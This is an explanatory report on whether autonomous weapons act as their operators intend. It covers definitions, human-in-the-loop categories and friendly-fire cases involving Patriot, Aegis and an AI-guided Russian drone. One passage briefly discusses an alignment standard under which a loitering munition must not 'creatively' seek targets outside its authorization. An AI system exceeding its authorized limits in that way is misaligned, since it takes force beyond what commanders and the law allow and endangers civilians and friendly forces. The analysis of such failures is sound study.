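# Do autonomous weapons do what their operators intend?

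## What would it mean for an autonomous weapon to do what its operator intends?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. A mine is a crude example. The rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship can also work this way, as can some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a sensor detects a target. Many newer drones look similar but are not autonomous in this sense, because a person still chooses each target.

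The operator of an autonomous weapon is the person who activates or directs it. Operators often cannot say in advance which vehicle or building the weapon will hit, so it can be hard to say what they intended. Whether a weapon does what its operator intends is also separate from whether that intention is right or lawful, since a weapon can carry out a criminal order exactly as intended.

### Which weapons count

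Two definitions of autonomous weapons recur in the debate. The fuller one comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to limit suffering in war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and the weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

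The other definition, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also requires senior officials to review many of these weapons. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little. A bigger revision may follow, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

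Both definitions depend on what the person does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The US Congressional Research Service makes this point about the American definition. A weapon can meet either definition without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive.

States have been slower to settle on wording. A UN group of governmental experts has worked on it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members argued over whether a weapon must also "identify" its target to qualify, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. The dispute matters because a weapon that lacks any function on the list falls outside the rules. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's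 *Rolling Text* (2025), included the word, along with a clause saying that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the characterisation in a later draft "workable and principled". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as a transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows.

People sometimes confuse several other kinds of system with autonomous weapons. A person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides when it fires, even if software helps with the flying. A drone with last-mile autonomy steers itself through the final seconds of an attack, typically because jamming has cut the radio link, but a person has already chosen the target. The ICRC excludes this kind of "locking on" from its definition, and the Department of Defense classes such a drone as semi-autonomous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood,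 Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "last mile" more broadly, to include missiles that make the final choice among targets within tight limits. Decision-support systems are targeting software that makes recommendations but does not fire weapons.

The difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon can be small. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects the individual target or "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone against the column of tanks on the north road has therefore chosen the target, while one who sends it against any tank of a given model in the valley has left the choice to software. A drone could also go from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight, if it lost the truck it was tracking and its software selected a similar-looking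 one.

The highest degree of autonomy is what Wood and colleagues call full mission autonomy, where a system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Air combat is a main area of development. Software from the German firm Helsing has flown a Gripen fighter in a test fight against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often classify the same systems by the role a person plays in each attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving the attack or being able to stop it.

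The loop terms fit the American categories only roughly. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons have a human on the loop. But a "fire and forget" missile also counts as semi-autonomous, and the operator who chose its target may be unable to call it back after launch. The Congressional Research Service treats the directive's concept of autonomy as "human out of the loop", although the directive expressly includes supervised weapons. Outlook India (2026) notes that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal classes, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

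US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon when the department set out to revise it, calls the requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a person can exercise judgment hours before a strike, when deciding where to switch the weapon on and for how long. The phrase has since entered US doctrine through the targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, which describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and "systems where AI initiates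 actions with human monitoring" as a future development, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Whose intention, and an intention to do what?

A sniper intends to hit a particular person, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon intends it to strike things of a certain kind, in a certain area, during a certain time. The weapon recognizes these things by a target profile, which only approximates the kind the operator has in mind. A profile for "enemy fuel truck" describes a shape, and a milk tanker may have the same shape. The weapon can then hit something that fits the profile exactly but that the operator never meant to hit. For this reason the ICRC wants commanders to assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

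Fidelity to intent is how closely a weapon's actions match what its operator meant, including limits the operator left unsaid. It requires carrying out intended attacks as well as avoiding unintended ones. A weapon that never fired would never hit the wrong thing, but it would be useless. The Department of Defense rules out such a weapon in its definition of failure, which sets the aim of reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

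The people responsible for a weapon may want different things from it. The designer fixes the target profile long in advance, perhaps with acceptance trials or export customers in mind. The state has treaty obligations and allies to keep. The commander wants a road closed by morning, and the operator may mostly want to launch and get away before enemy artillery finds the site. The directive pairs "commander and operator intentions" as though the two always agreed. It makes sense to measure the weapon against both when they do agree, but otherwise any claim that the weapon did as intended has to specify whose intention is meant.

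### Four levels of fidelity

Even one person's order has four layers. The first is the literal instruction. The second is the goal, which officers call the commander's intent. It is the purpose and desired end of the mission, and a commander states it so that subordinates can act rightly when circumstances change. The third is the permitted methods, chiefly the rules of engagement, which set when and against whom a force may use its weapons. The fourth is the values and law that the operator takes for granted without stating them.

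AI researchers tend to call all of this "alignment". Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define the alignment of a military system as its consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Their example is a loitering munition, which must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" seek targets outside its authorization. They admit that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a normative judgment, and that heavy constraints may reduce performance somewhat. They do not discuss that, if the standard is whatever constraints commanders set, any weapon counts as aligned when its commander sets none. They also want the system to stay within lawful orders, but that is a different standard, and the two coincide only when the commander follows the law.

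The American definition of an unintended engagement has the same problem. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This works well when the commander means to obey the law. But if a commander means to kill civilians and the weapon hits exactly the people he chose, he has committed a war crime, and the main part of the definition still doesn't count the engagement as unintended.

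Legal duties fall on people, so an attack can be unlawful even when the weapon does exactly what its operator intends. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, and that humans remain accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. But the ICRC also holds that existing law prohibits any weapon that its users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, so a weapon that departs far enough from its operator's intentions is unlawful whoever uses it.

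### The fuel tanks and the family

Suppose an armoured brigade is refuelling along a river road. A commander wants to delay it by two days and orders an operator to destroy its fuel before six in the morning. The operator marks out ten kilometres of the road, loads a target profile for cylindrical storage tanks and launches an armed drone. The drone is an autonomous weapon under both definitions because the operator has chosen a type of object but not the specific tanks to hit. At a farm depot, its camera detects four storage tanks that fit the profile, and a family is sheltering beside the nearest one.

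On the literal order, the drone attacks. The tanks fit and it is not yet six.

The commander's goal allows more options than the literal order. If the tanks are empty, destroying them carries out the order but does not help the commander. If they are full, a strike on the pump might serve him just as well, as might a strike an hour later, when the family has moved on. But the goal alone does not protect the family, and following it can make matters worse. A drone that pursued only the delay might follow the fuel lorries into a hospital courtyard, which the literal order did not require.

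Suppose next that the rules of engagement forbid an attack with civilians inside 200 metres unless the commander approves. Then the drone should hold off and request approval. The directive has a similar general provision, which requires a system to break off or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement consistently with commander and operator intentions. The drone can apply the rule only if its software can detect a family. If the software's only category is "storage tank", the drone will break the rule and nothing on the operator's screen will show that the rule applied.

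If the rules of engagement don't cover the situation, the drone can be guided only by what its operator left unsaid. Most commanders would assume that nobody needs to be told what to do about a family, but the law doesn't forbid every attack in which civilians will die. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to harm them excessively in relation to the expected military advantage, and it requires feasible precautions. Whether these deaths would be excessive depends partly on what the brigade would do with the two days. The tanks may not even be a lawful target, since a farm's fuel store is a civilian object until an army uses it, and the ICRC warns that judging such objects depends on contextual cues ill-suited to target profiles. In this situation, the drone would probably best follow its operator's intent by returning the decision to a person.

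A rough test for all four levels is to ask what the operator and commander would have said if they had seen the camera picture. Depending on their answer, the same explosion can count as what they intended or not.

| What the people wanted | What the drone does | Fidelity | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would have called off the strike | Strikes, because the software does not register the family | Failure | Depends on the precautions they took |
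| The commander knew of the family and judged the harm proportionate | Strikes | Faithful | Lawful if that judgment was sound and precautions were adequate |
| The commander wanted the family dead | Strikes | Faithful execution of a bad order | Unlawful |
| The commander wanted the family dead | Breaks off, because the software registers civilians | Failure towards the commander, though perhaps faithful to the state's rules | The drone makes no unlawful strike |
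| Both wanted the army's fuel destroyed | Strikes a village's heating-oil tank of the same shape | Failure: an unintended engagement | Depends on precautions and on how foreseeable the error was |
| Both wanted the tanks destroyed, and no family is there | Breaks off, because the software takes a tarpaulin for people | Failure | No breach |

Someone watching from the air could not tell the first three strikes apart without knowing what the commander knew and wanted, which can rarely be learned from the wreckage. The table also shows why fidelity is a poor measure of harm. The family survives because the drone breaks off against the commander's wishes. When the drone turns back from a tarpaulin, it also fails to do what he intended, and nobody at the depot is hurt.

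### Three technologies

How much of an order can be conveyed to a weapon depends on how the weapon works. In rule-based automation, engineers write the conditions for attack by hand. For example, a rule may classify an object on radar as a missile if it is heading towards the ship above a certain speed. Anyone with access to the rules can work out what they prescribe in a situation the engineers foresaw. But the order's goal and unspoken limits affect the weapon's behaviour only as far as someone has turned them into rules.

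With learned image recognition, engineers train a neural network on example pictures until it can sort new ones, so nobody writes down the target profile. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at ordinary film or computer frame rates and wonder whether it is enough for a weapon, though they acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames with care. Such a weapon still follows a literal order, but its description of the target is less exact and may cover cases that no engineer thought to write a rule for.

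A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that breaks an instruction into steps and carries them out with software tools. It takes orders in ordinary words, so a commander can include the purpose, the rules of engagement and the reasons for them in the order itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model then acts on them as the commander meant. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders in battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer said in a statement carried by NDTV that human judgment would be at the centre of every targeting decision. Such agents fall outside both definitions of an autonomous weapon as long as a person really chooses the target.

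## How have automated air defences come to fire on the wrong target?

Air defences have the longest record of rule-based automation in weapons, because a crew may have only about a minute to stop an incoming missile. Most of the public evidence concerns two American systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot is an army battery of radars and interceptor missiles. Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, tracks and classifies what the ship's radar detects and can automate the whole sequence up to firing. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake. In most of these cases a person gave the order to fire, so the record mainly concerns how a wrong identification gets past a human check.

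### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Their computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF signal. IFF, or "identification friend or foe", is a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado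 beginning its descent matched them.

The crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado sent no IFF signal because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought this made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew talked to battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. The board uses "autonomous" to describe this isolation, not the software. It thought the system would probably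 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF transponder, and the command's investigators found no negligence. The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and the routes that planners had set for returning aircraft.

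The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the missile hit what they aimed at. But the target profile covered more than they meant to shoot, so they fired on something they didn't intend to.

### The Hornet

Ten days later a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

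CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, reconstructed what happened. Patriot batteries had moved north to protect advancing troops against chemical attack. White and the pilot of another F/A-18C Hornet were returning from bombing Baghdad, and an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking their jets and reporting them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked the jets but listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the E-3's. It then classified White's jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. The operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track. The firing units switched to "operate" mode on the operator's order, and the system launched automatically a few seconds later.

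The radars themselves may have created the false missile. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist, according to *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents. Central Command's investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Their published summary did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database.

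It is hard to say whether the operator approved this particular attack or switched on a weapon that then attacked by itself. CNA treats the order to switch modes as the activation and the launch as a later stage. On that reading, the battery met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon for a few seconds, although CNA prefers to call the battery's functions "automated".

### A system built for a different war

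The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth.

The board was much more critical of the incidents involving friendly aircraft. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and board members were puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Given that record, Central Command's emphasis on one failed transponder seems unconvincing. Patriot, Aegis and the early-warning aircraft did not share tracks in the way commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust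 the software, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The board thought such a protocol suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq the nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken a friendly aircraft for one on only one sortie in a thousand, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. About four out of five contacts labelled as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. With 400 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would raise one false alarm and 400 real ones. An operator who could safely trust the screen during that heavy attack would therefore usually be wrong to trust it in Iraq. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

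### Iran Air 655

Operators already had that control on the cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of speedboat attacks on merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

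The official investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators attributed much of this error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit one.

Later research, which Ding reviews, attributes the mistake to information overload and the design of the displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued forcefully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The crew may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft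 for its altitude.

Another reconstruction attributes more of the fault to the software. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one that a nearby American ship had entered, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have received accurate data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of data for the airliner. Aegis had no alert for this change.

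### Three theories of accidents

The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns are standard cases in a long debate about why complex technology fails. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both highly complex, so that their parts interact in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so that small problems spread quickly. According to the theory, responding quickly requires central authority, while handling an unfamiliar fault requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment, and no organisation can fully provide both. Scholars of high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They credit the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers to deference to experienced operators, a habit of learning from failures, and authority that can move up or down as the situation requires.

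Ding thinks both schools begin their analysis too late, after a system has entered service. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and soldiers try the product near the end. As a result, confusing displays survive, nobody learns early on how soldiers will actually use the system, and faults are expensive to fix by the time they emerge. His clearest example is a Patriot battery's failure to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The battery failed because a timing error grew worse the longer its computer ran. Specialists had written a patch but had not rushed it out, because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart.

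Ding tests the theories on Vincennes, the Patriot incidents and two cases in which no weapons were fired. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker after confusion over its touch-screen steering, and ten sailors died. In 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from its in-house team, Kessel Run, to schedule the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul.

| Case | Normal accidents | High-reliability organisations | Ding's account |
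|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Fits, if track numbers really did switch | Fits: the crew had little experience of Aegis under stress | Fits: the display lacked an indicator that an engineer had wanted |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Poor fit: testers already knew of the risk | Fits: training stressed speed and trust | Fits: a known fault stayed in the software |
| Patriot and the Hornet | Good fit, if ghost tracks were the cause | Fits: the operator did not check the track | Weaker fit: the interaction was hard to foresee |
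| McCain | Partial fit: complex controls in a crowded strait | Fits: a tired crew with too little training | Fits: designers had not consulted the Navy's own human-factors experts |
| Kabul airlift | Poor fit: demand exceeded the software's design, yet the airlift ran safely | Poor fit: a 17-day scramble left little time for learning | Fits: programmers fixed an outage within 12 hours, with users' help |

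Ding's account is strongest where people knew about a fault and did not fix it. Before the war, operational testing had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it, so the loss of the Tornado was foreseeable. Ding also shows why official inquiries may understate the role of design. The Fogarty report mentions the captain of the Vincennes more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA. Ding argues that the serving officers who usually staff such inquiries would rather not implicate senior procurement officials.

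Ding is less convincing when he argues that better operators could have done little about Patriot's failures because they had so little time and information. The British board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and the E-3 had already reported White's jet as friendly. Several other causes on the board's list, such as the delayed communications equipment and the missing IFF codes, have little to do with how contractors wrote the software. Ding's only example of success, the Kabul airlift, is a single operation in which the software planned flights. He accepts that a failure there would have had very different consequences, and that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

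### The Gettysburg and after

A shootdown in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, which Ding did not study, offers another test. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like Vincennes (American Homefront Project, 2025), was defending an American carrier group against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. Its crew mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

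The Navy published its investigation of the shootdown in December 2025. The findings reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* suggest that automation contributed by giving the crew bad information. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was down. The datalink that shares aircraft positions also kept dropping out. Navy officers said that the IFF software problem affected more than cruisers, and that the service had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But the captain decided to fire, and investigators judged that decision wrong given the information he had.

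Each of the three theories explains part of this shootdown, so it makes little sense to pick one as the explanation. A helicopter landing had forced the cruiser to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, while the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Normal accident theory is about such coincidences. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had missed the planning for that day's strike, which is a failure of organisation. The software defect fits Ding's account.

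Two other cases from 2026 are harder to classify. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported that three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March in what Central Command called an "apparent friendly fire incident", and that all six crew survived. Early accounts in Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile* said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at them, though one American official thought ground-based defences might have played a part. On 4 December a US F-16 went down near Iran, and *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that another American fighter had probably hit it. Both cases look like mistakes by pilots, but these early reports do not establish whether faulty identification equipment misled anyone.

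### Many weapons with the same fault

Each of these incidents involved only a few aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) worries that the harm could be greater without a person to stop the next shot. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before an operator can correct it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A person can halt a semi-autonomous weapon after one mistake by withholding the next approval, but an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type had the same fault, they could all do this at once, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

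Buying more weapons spreads risk only if their failures are independent. Suppose each of ten weapons has a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing on friendly forces during a mission. The chance that all ten do so is one in 10³⁰ if the failures are independent, but it can be as high as one in a thousand if all ten run the same software and encounter the same triggering conditions.

Two batteries made the same error when they misidentified White's jet. A second battery's agreement seems to confirm a classification, but it is weak evidence if both batteries have the same flaw or their radars are causing errors in each other. However, up to 40 American Patriot units took part in the war, and together they shot down two friendly aircraft in 30 days. The faults seem to have been dangerous only in combination with other conditions, such as a silent transponder and a particular flight path.

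Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than Scharre suggests. On the Gettysburg, people decided whether to fire each missile, and a second still followed the first. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that, according to investigators, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A person can stop a series of mistakes only after noticing the first one, and people who rely on the same faulty information as the weapon may not notice it.

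### Judging by results

CNA concludes more broadly that diplomats should worry less about who pulls the trigger and more about how often weapons hit the wrong people. Its evidence is that people often misidentify targets. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook a sickle for a gun and fired on girls cutting grass. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent.

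Precise equipment did not solve the problem either. One study found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, which CNA attributes to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. Results improved after 2009, when commanders did more of the work before the fighting, for example by studying normal civilian activity in an area. Applying this approach to White's death means looking at decisions made long before the launch. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and operators had not learned to compare the E-3's tracks with their own.

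CNA therefore wants states to compare the rates of inadvertent engagement for autonomous and other weapons, a sensible standard that nobody can apply yet. If autonomous weapons had the lower rate, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires.

### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the weapon could have failed. Inquiries supply only the first number, because investigators examine shootdowns and not the days on which a battery identified every aircraft correctly.

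The best figures are for Patriot in 2003, but the error rate varies widely depending on how it is calculated. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. In one of the three, the battery never fired; its radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy system and destroyed it. When Patriots did fire, they engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of those engagements were mistakes. Per coalition sortie, the rate was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had possibly observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation roughly one in a million or less.

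The 18 percent is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot, although it may include many flights that never came near a Patriot. To judge the software, one would need to know how often it misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. No such count is public, but pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. There is only slightly more public data on correct decisions not to fire. Central Command said that batteries left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

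Even a reliable error rate for Patriot would need a comparable human rate to be judged against. The similarity between Patriot's 18 percent and the 17 percent of American casualties caused by friendly fire in the same war does not show that machines and people do about equally badly, because the first figure is a share of engagements and the second a share of casualties. Neither figure includes the times when someone correctly held fire.

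## What have drones that choose their own targets done in combat?

After the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns, investigators could question the crews and reconstruct what their screens had displayed. They can rarely do this for a drone that flies out of radio contact and picks its target by camera, because no crew is watching and the explosion usually destroys the drone's computer. Only a few combat cases are public, and most information about them comes from officials of a country at war or from drone makers.

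### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. They were Molniyas, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that look like model planes. Earlier waves of drones had driven people near the station to shelter against the wall of a building. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* reports that Oksana Ishchenko, who worked at the station, was standing beside Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was crying with fear. When people shouted that a plane was coming, Bubynets and several others ran into a car park. The drone failed to clear an apartment block next to the station, hit the wall and exploded. Bubynets died in hospital. Two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

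Russian air strikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, but one drone that killed three Ukrainians seems to have had no pilot. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular station. Its software then picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Their evidence is stronger on some points than on others.

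| Point | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Operators sent the drone to that petrol station | Ukrainian officers and experts | Likely, since Russia had attacked other petrol stations in the city |
| Nobody steered it | Air defence officials, who noted no radio signals from the group; investigators, who found cameras but no antennas | Fairly firm |
| The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | Nvidia, which recognised the module in photographs by Times reporters | Firm for the two unexploded drones in the photographs |
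| The software had learned to attack propane tanks, among other things | Ukrainian officials, who read the code | Plausible, but it depends on their word |
| The software had picked the tanks on this flight | Experts and officers | An inference, which Kramer marks as "most likely" |
| The drone hit the wall instead of its target | Ukrainian officials and people at the scene | Firm, though the cause of the collision is unknown |

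The missing antennas don't prove that the drones chose their own targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone on a preset route doesn't need an antenna either. Nor does a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators would presumably have noticed the cable. The code is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the Nvidia module had no encryption, so they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the types of target it had been trained to attack.

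It is unclear whether this module came from the drone that killed the three people or from another one in the group. The Times article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a point-by-point summary by the exiled Russian news site. But Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates the first AI-guided Molniya test flights to May. Ukrainian intelligence had also described an older Russian drone, the V2U, that had the same kind of computer and could select targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The Ukrainian explanation is therefore probably right, though an outside check of the code would make that much more certain.

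Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The operators selected a petrol station as the target, and the drone missed it. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly reports that the drone "independently" selected and struck the station.

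This also makes it uncertain whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. It fits the ICRC's definition, because the operators did not choose the specific tank. But the propane tanks at one petrol station probably count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American directive. If the software was free to attack any propane tank it passed on the way, the drone would be autonomous under the directive too. How tightly its programmers limited the search is not public.

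### What did the operators want?

The drone's literal instruction was apparently to hit certain objects at the petrol station, but it ran into a building that stood in its way. This seems to have been a flying error, which a human pilot might also have made, so the strike provides little evidence about how well the software recognises propane tanks.

The goal behind the instruction is harder to judge. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres, but nobody has established why it chose those targets. The drone failed if the commander wanted to burn down a petrol station, but the crash may have been useful if he wanted to test the software. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are training the system and looking for errors to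 correct, according to Digi24.

Nothing is public about the rules of engagement for these flights. The Russians had to build any limit into the software before launch, because without a radio link nobody could steer the drone away from the people by the wall or call it back. The target types that Ukrainian officials described were objects such as propane tanks. It is unknown whether the software could also detect bystanders, or whether anyone had wanted it to.

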